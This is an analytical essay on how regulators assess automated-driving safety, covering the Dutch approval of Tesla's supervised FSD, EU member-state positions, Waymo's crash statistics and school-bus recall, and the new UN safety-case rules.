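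The American results also have to transfer to Europe. RDW states that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable one-to-one. IEC 61508 would treat the European version as a new element under different conditions of use. Tesla therefore has strong statistics for the American version but weak statistics for the one it sells in Europe.

### What RDW checked itself

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing with the authority's own equipment. The tests took place on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and in extreme weather. RDW also checked how Tesla had collected its data and had its own data experts independently review the statistical analysis.

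RDW compared recent European Teslas without the system to test cars with it that had driven in Europe. The data included 1.8 million kilometres of driving. Using European data avoids having to assume that American results apply in Europe. But 1.8 million kilometres (about 1.1 million miles) is too little driving to establish a collision rate, so RDW's conclusion must rest mainly on its own tests, other measures of driving and driver monitoring. RDW has not published the test results, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during an approval.

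In April the authority described the system as safer than other driver-assistance systems. In June it wrote "at least as safe", which is closer to what Article 39 requires and easier to defend.

The Star's *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026), a Reuters report, found that Tesla had told European authorities that cars using the system travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. The calculation compared crashes that set off airbags with a national rate that included much milder ones, and new Teslas with a much older national fleet. RDW replied that it does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics.

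The evidence file avoids the first of these errors by using the same definition of a collision for both groups. It partly repeats the second by comparing the system with early Teslas that have no active safety features. That comparison produces the largest reductions, of 71% to 90%.

RDW has also increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly for now, and can investigate or impose measures if the data are concerning. Gouweleeuw and Mostert add that RDW assesses how software updates affect the exemptions. This assessment addresses the risk of a bad update more directly than a collision rate from last year's version does.

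By June nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. If that meant no major collisions, the 95% upper bound on the major collision rate would be 0.20 per million miles, below the European manual average of 0.28. This would be the best statistical evidence so far for the European version with ordinary drivers. But RDW does not define a relevant incident. At the manual rates, about 4 major and 13 minor collisions would be expected over that distance, so an assessor would want to know whether there were none or whether RDW had judged some irrelevant.

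### The road-safety council's questions

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, wrote to RDW six days after the approval. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked for public evidence that the system improves safety beyond existing crash-avoidance features. It also asked how well the camera detects a driver holding a phone, whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other countries, and how RDW had assessed overreliance during months of use.

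The council cited American research that found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents crashes beyond those that features such as emergency braking already prevent. This finding partly supports Tesla's case. Article 39 requires the system to be as safe as one that complies with Regulation 171, but Tesla's file mostly compares it with manual driving. If compliant systems are no safer than manual driving with emergency braking, the crash rate for manual driving is a reasonable substitute for the rate for compliant systems.

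ETSC (2026) later urged transport ministers not to recognise the approval until someone other than the manufacturer had answered its questions. It cited two American investigations, one into cars that ran red lights and the other into failures to warn drivers when camera visibility was poor. An American safety board had also linked overreliance on assisted driving to two fatal crashes.

RDW addresses some of these points in its explanation, such as the range of test conditions and the monitoring after approval, but it does not provide the evidence itself or say how long-term overreliance was tested. The question about red lights is fair, because in Tesla's fixed-route results the safety driver had to take over in one of every 40 encounters with a traffic light. Some of those failures may have been harmless, such as waiting too long, but the published totals do not separate them.

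The council also asked who would investigate a serious crash, because Europe has no independent body for this. ETSC (2026) argues that authorities should treat such crashes like aviation incidents, since a software failure implicates every vehicle with the same software.

### Why other countries agreed or objected

Other EU countries may recognise the Dutch approval before the EU as a whole decides. Twelve had done so by early December, most recently Italy. Their published reasons rarely depend on Tesla's statistics. According to Just Auto, an Estonian official had concerns about speeding but said the country approved the system because drivers remain responsible, and Denmark's road authority also stressed that drivers are responsible for their speed. A Greek regulator did cite American accident data, without confirming whether it came from Tesla.

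Finland's Traficom (2026) took a positive view overall, reporting that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver and copes with difficult weather. It also examined whether the driver can correct a sudden mistake, because a driver whose hands are off the wheel must first grip it while it may be turning. Its other concerns included overtaking on winding two-lane roads, where the cameras may not see far enough ahead. An average collision rate from North America, where most of the miles were on highways, would not show either problem.

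The most common objection was to speed. Drivers could originally let the system exceed the detected limit by up to 50%, which allowed 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Tesla justified this partly by saying that flexibility is needed when the system misreads the limit. World Auto Forum's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* quotes the Swedish Transport Administration's warning against "allowing automated systems to systematically exceed legal speed limits". The agency recommended voting against the system unless Tesla removed the function.

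Tesla reduced the margin to 10% in the autumn, and the Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the margin now resets to zero each time the car starts, that the driver must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and that attention warnings come earlier. These changes limit specific hazards by design, so regulators can check them without estimating a collision rate.

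### The vote in December

EU-wide approval requires support from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The responsible committee did not vote at two earlier meetings. San Vicente (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD* that the next meeting was moved from 1 December 2026 to 7 December, and then to 15 December, when a vote is possible.

France, which had initially opposed the system, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that the French ministry had asked Tesla for enhanced monitoring on French roads. Germany had not recognised the Dutch approval by early December. According to Jakobi, the European Commission wrote that all parties involved still considered technical changes necessary before an EU-wide release.

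If the committee rejects the proposal, the existing national approvals expire after six months. If it agrees, Traficom expects the Commission to spend about two years adapting the general rules, after which other manufacturers could use the same technology without an exemption. The adapted rules would have to specify what evidence manufacturers should provide if, unlike Tesla, they do not have two billion miles of driving in America to draw on. The UN rules for driverless vehicles do not apply to Tesla's system, because it still requires a driver.

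## Driverless cars under safety-case regulation

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Unlike cars using Tesla's supervised system, Waymo's have nobody at the wheel to correct mistakes, though they can get advice from remote staff. On average, Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers. In the autumn of 2025, however, they repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. New UN rules for automated driving, adopted on 24 June 2026, require a safety case from the manufacturer and can be used to judge what such a case should have covered.

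### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 89% of them in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
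|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

Most of the counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, as Waymo does for its crash rates, and treat the human rate as exact. Chance cannot plausibly explain reductions this large.

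The comparison depends more on how Waymo built the human benchmark. Its researchers took police-reported crashes and annual mileage from the counties where the cars operate, and left out freeways. They then gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are generally higher in dense areas.

They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers therefore counts twice, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver counts once for Waymo. This is the right method, but it makes the human rate look high to anyone used to ordinary crash statistics. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

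The largest adjustment is for injuries nobody reports to the police. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate accordingly. Without that adjustment, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

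The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it comes from only three crashes. Waymo classifies a crash as serious from the police report, and marks it as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the estimate from 95% to 91%, which is still a very good result.

### Objections to the comparison

Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the cars limited because they drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Hawkins's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Waymo replies that the human figures come from the same areas and types of road, that it must report even minor crashes to NHTSA, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. This reply is a good answer for the cities where Waymo operates now, but it does not show how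 the cars would perform in heavy snow, which neither the Waymo data nor the human data include.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a lenient standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo says nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers, but it has better evidence on the age of cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for human drivers of recent models.

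Waymo also acknowledges that it cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, because its mileage data are annual averages. It does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. RAND's calculation of 275 million miles, which the fleet has nearly reached, was for a fleet with no deaths.

The figures also combine every software release since the service began. Waymo says that splitting them by release would leave too few miles for each. This is true for crash rates, but the combined total does not reveal a fault that one release introduced and a later one removed.

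None of these objections comes close to explaining the difference from human drivers. Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before making this comparison, using a safety case and a set of acceptance criteria. It treats the crash data as a later check on that process, not as proof that the release was safe enough.

### What the cars did at school buses

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the bus driver turns the signals off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the stop arm, while children were getting off on the right.

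NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The notice lists only that incident, which the agency learned about from a media report. The investigators considered it highly likely that there had been others, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo gave its own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers file for a recall. The software had long included features to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove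 the car on to clear the road.

This is a systematic failure in the strict sense, caused by an interaction between an old feature and a new prediction method. The sensors may have worked correctly. The cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, so they would have passed a test that checked only whether they detected it.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, while analysing why the cars were passing more buses. On 30 October the company decided to correct it outside the normal release schedule, and the new software reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It no longer prioritises avoiding an obstruction over staying stopped for a bus, and it includes other improvements around school buses that Waymo does not describe. Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

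How many times this happened depends on who was counting:

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations linked to the fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin school district | Violations it had documented | 19 |
| Atlanta public schools | Violations they had recorded | 6 |
| NHTSA | All incidents identified in its investigation | Not public |

The Austin and Atlanta figures come from Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo reported no collisions.

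### The failures continued after the fix

At least five of the Austin incidents came after Waymo said it had issued an update, according to TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe*. The school district asked the company to keep its cars off the road during student pickup and drop-off. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient.

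The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later incident with a different cause. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for an oncoming school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

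The November fix may have worked as intended in this case, since the car waited for an answer before moving. But Waymo had removed only one of at least two causes of the hazard, because a mistake by a remote assistant in Michigan puts a child crossing the road in the same danger as a mistake by the prediction software. Waymo states that an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice, but an audit of procedures cannot rule out individual wrong answers.

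In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was supposedly complete. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening the query does not mean it has found the fix defective. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

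That response is encouraging but hard to evaluate, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and schools close for the summer. The useful figure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car waited until the signals turned off. Waymo's cars record their surroundings, so the company could probably calculate it.

### Why the crash rate did not reveal the fault

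The simplest reason is that the cars hit nobody. A car that passes a stopped bus without a collision adds miles but no crash to Waymo's record, so it slightly lowers the crash rate.

A few collisions would hardly have changed the crash statistics either. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November. At Waymo's usual rate, the fleet would have about 12 injury crashes over that distance. If the cars had illegally passed 100 buses in that time and injured a child during one of those passes, there would have been 13 injury crashes instead of 12. That difference is well within ordinary variation, and the reduction over the whole record would still round to 82%.

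Breaking the crashes down further would not have helped to find the fault. Waymo's breakdown by city, severity and type is useful, showing for example that the reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, but it covers only crashes. The fault was a breach of a traffic rule under one condition, and only a count of events under that condition could reveal it.

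Cameras on Austin's school buses record vehicles that pass the stop arm, the school district kept a list, and someone in Atlanta made a video. Waymo's field monitoring also found an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. The company later classed this as the first known case. An increase in such events led the engineers to look for the cause, which they found by analysing the software.

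A test aimed at stopped school buses would have needed few runs. If the August release drove on too early in 1% of encounters with them, 299 independent simulated encounters would have had a 95% chance of exposing the fault, by the failure-free test rule. The encounters would have had to vary, with the bus ahead, oncoming or across a junction, and with other priority vehicles nearby. Someone would also have had to think to rerun them after a change to the prediction software that had no obvious connection with school buses.

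Waymo has since recalled its software for other faults that depend on particular conditions. NHTSA (2026) describes cars that slowed for standing water on faster roads and then drove into it. In another recall, the software could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed, according to NHTSA. While it worked on remedies, Waymo tightened the weather limits for the first fault and restricted freeway driving for the second. Restricting where or when the cars drive can control a systematic failure before anyone has corrected it, and is close to what the Austin school district had asked for.

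Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* quotes Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, announcing the recall. He cited twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers, then conceded that the cars' behaviour "should be better". Both points were correct. The low crash rate was a reason to keep the service as a whole running, but it was not evidence on whether the cars should drive past schools when students are arriving.

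### What the UN rules require

The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted two texts on automated driving because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale, as in Europe and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

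Neither the draft Regulation No. 185 nor the global regulation yet applies to a Waymo car in Austin. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July. They have six months to object, and it will fail only if more than a fifth of them do. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), each country decides through its own legal process whether to adopt all or part of the global regulation.

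The two texts have the same main requirements. The first requirement is a safety management system, which is the manufacturer's organisation and procedures for finding and controlling risks. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that this system must cover the whole life of the driving system and that auditors must examine it. Draft guidance collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, describes what an authority should check, including the safety policy, the qualifications of people who make safety decisions, training plans and communication channels. Like TÜV Rheinland's process certificate, a successful audit would not show that anyone had used the manufacturer's procedures to consider school buses.

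The manufacturer must also submit a safety case showing that the system can perform the entire driving task without unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the global regulation, lists simulation, test tracks and real roads as sources of test evidence. These complement each other because simulation can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times, a track can confirm a few of those results with a real car, and public roads can produce situations that nobody thought to simulate.

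Simulated results count only if the simulator is good enough, so the rules set credibility criteria for test environments, including virtual ones. Simulator credibility was a weak point of the safe.trAIn project. The school-bus fault, however, would have been easier to simulate faithfully than a camera image in fog, because it arose in how the software predicted and reacted to other vehicles. A developer could replay real recordings of stopped buses through each new release.

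The authority can run its own confirmatory tests. According to proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an assessor may choose scenarios based on the system's operational design domain, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case. Simulated tests must stay within what the simulator can handle. An assessor who worked only from the manufacturer's claims could miss whatever the manufacturer had missed. Starting from the operational design domain, such as residential streets on weekday mornings, would soon lead the assessor to consider a school bus, even if the manufacturer had not.

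After deployment, the manufacturer must monitor performance continuously and report certain occurrences. The cars must carry a data recorder so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Under draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers should track separate indicators for the driving system and the management system.

### A careful driver instead of a number

The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted these rules told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). An engineer used to SILs might look for a maximum failure rate, but neither UN News nor NHTSA mentions a numerical limit for crashes in describing the rules.

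The main standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance describes this as a general concept and asks manufacturers to explain how they determined and applied it. They may compare the system with a model of a reference driver, define how a careful driver would behave in given situations, or combine approaches. The proposal does not presume that any approach is better than the others.

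This standard is stricter than the one in Waymo's crash comparison, which compares its cars with all human drivers, many of whom are neither competent nor careful. In the incident of 12 January, five human drivers also passed the school bus, so the Waymo car did no worse than the traffic around it, but a careful driver would have waited. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers improperly pass school buses. Under the UN standard, that rate would not excuse the cars.

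The guidance allows statistics about ordinary drivers as evidence if the manufacturer selects, processes and interprets them appropriately. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) includes a proposal encouraging manufacturers to justify the number of participants in human tests with a calculation and to state their assumptions. Neither provision sets a confidence level or a minimum sample size. A manufacturer therefore has to defend each statistical claim on its merits, and the outcome will depend heavily on how well the assessor understands statistics.

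The guidance is not final. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest adoption date, and the guidance cannot add requirements to the regulations.

### Would the rules have caught the school-bus fault?

The rules would probably have required some evidence about school buses. UN News reports that manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and stopping for a school bus is a traffic rule in the cities concerned. One annex of Regulation No. 185 also lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, which an assessor can use as a starting point for asking about particular situations.

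It is less certain that Waymo would have had to make a separate argument about school buses. A manufacturer could cover them in a general claim that the car obeys traffic rules, supported by a high average pass rate over thousands of scenarios. Tesla's fixed-route tests showed how much such an average can conceal. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each safety case should suit the particular system and its operational design domain, and assessors should judge it on its own merits. Under that guidance, an assessor could demand a separate argument but would not have to.

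Even a separate argument would have needed careful wording. The claim "the car detects a stopped school bus and stops" was largely true of the August release, but the claim "the car remains stopped until the bus switches off its signals" failed.

A greater difficulty is that a safety case can stop being true after it is submitted. The features behind the fault had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour, so a safety case that Waymo submitted in July 2025 could have contained a sound argument about school buses that no longer held in September. To prevent this, the manufacturer has to retest the claim with every release, even those that seem unrelated to it. Waymo already evaluates every candidate release against its acceptance criteria, as its safety case requires, but the fault still reached the road. The UN rules would have added an outside auditor, who might have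 asked whether the release tests included waiting at a school bus.

The UN rules would have been more useful once the fault appeared. In the United States, a media report prompted the investigation, NHTSA had to request information from Waymo, and the agency began a formal review of the fix a year after Waymo installed it. The UN approach requires continuous monitoring and reporting, and the draft guidance links reported occurrences to analysis, software updates and further improvement. Under that guidance, corrective actions may also concern the organisation as well as the driving system. This would cover the remote assistant's wrong answer, which the software recall did not.

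A manufacturer could meet these duties with a performance indicator for this condition, such as the share of stopped school buses at which the car waited long enough. In a few weeks of term time, a fleet of nearly 3,000 cars could probably collect the 2,995 failure-free encounters needed for a 0.1% limit on the failure rate. The regulator would still have to decide how low that rate must be before the cars may drive near schools at pick-up time, and the only guidance in the rules is the example of a careful driver.
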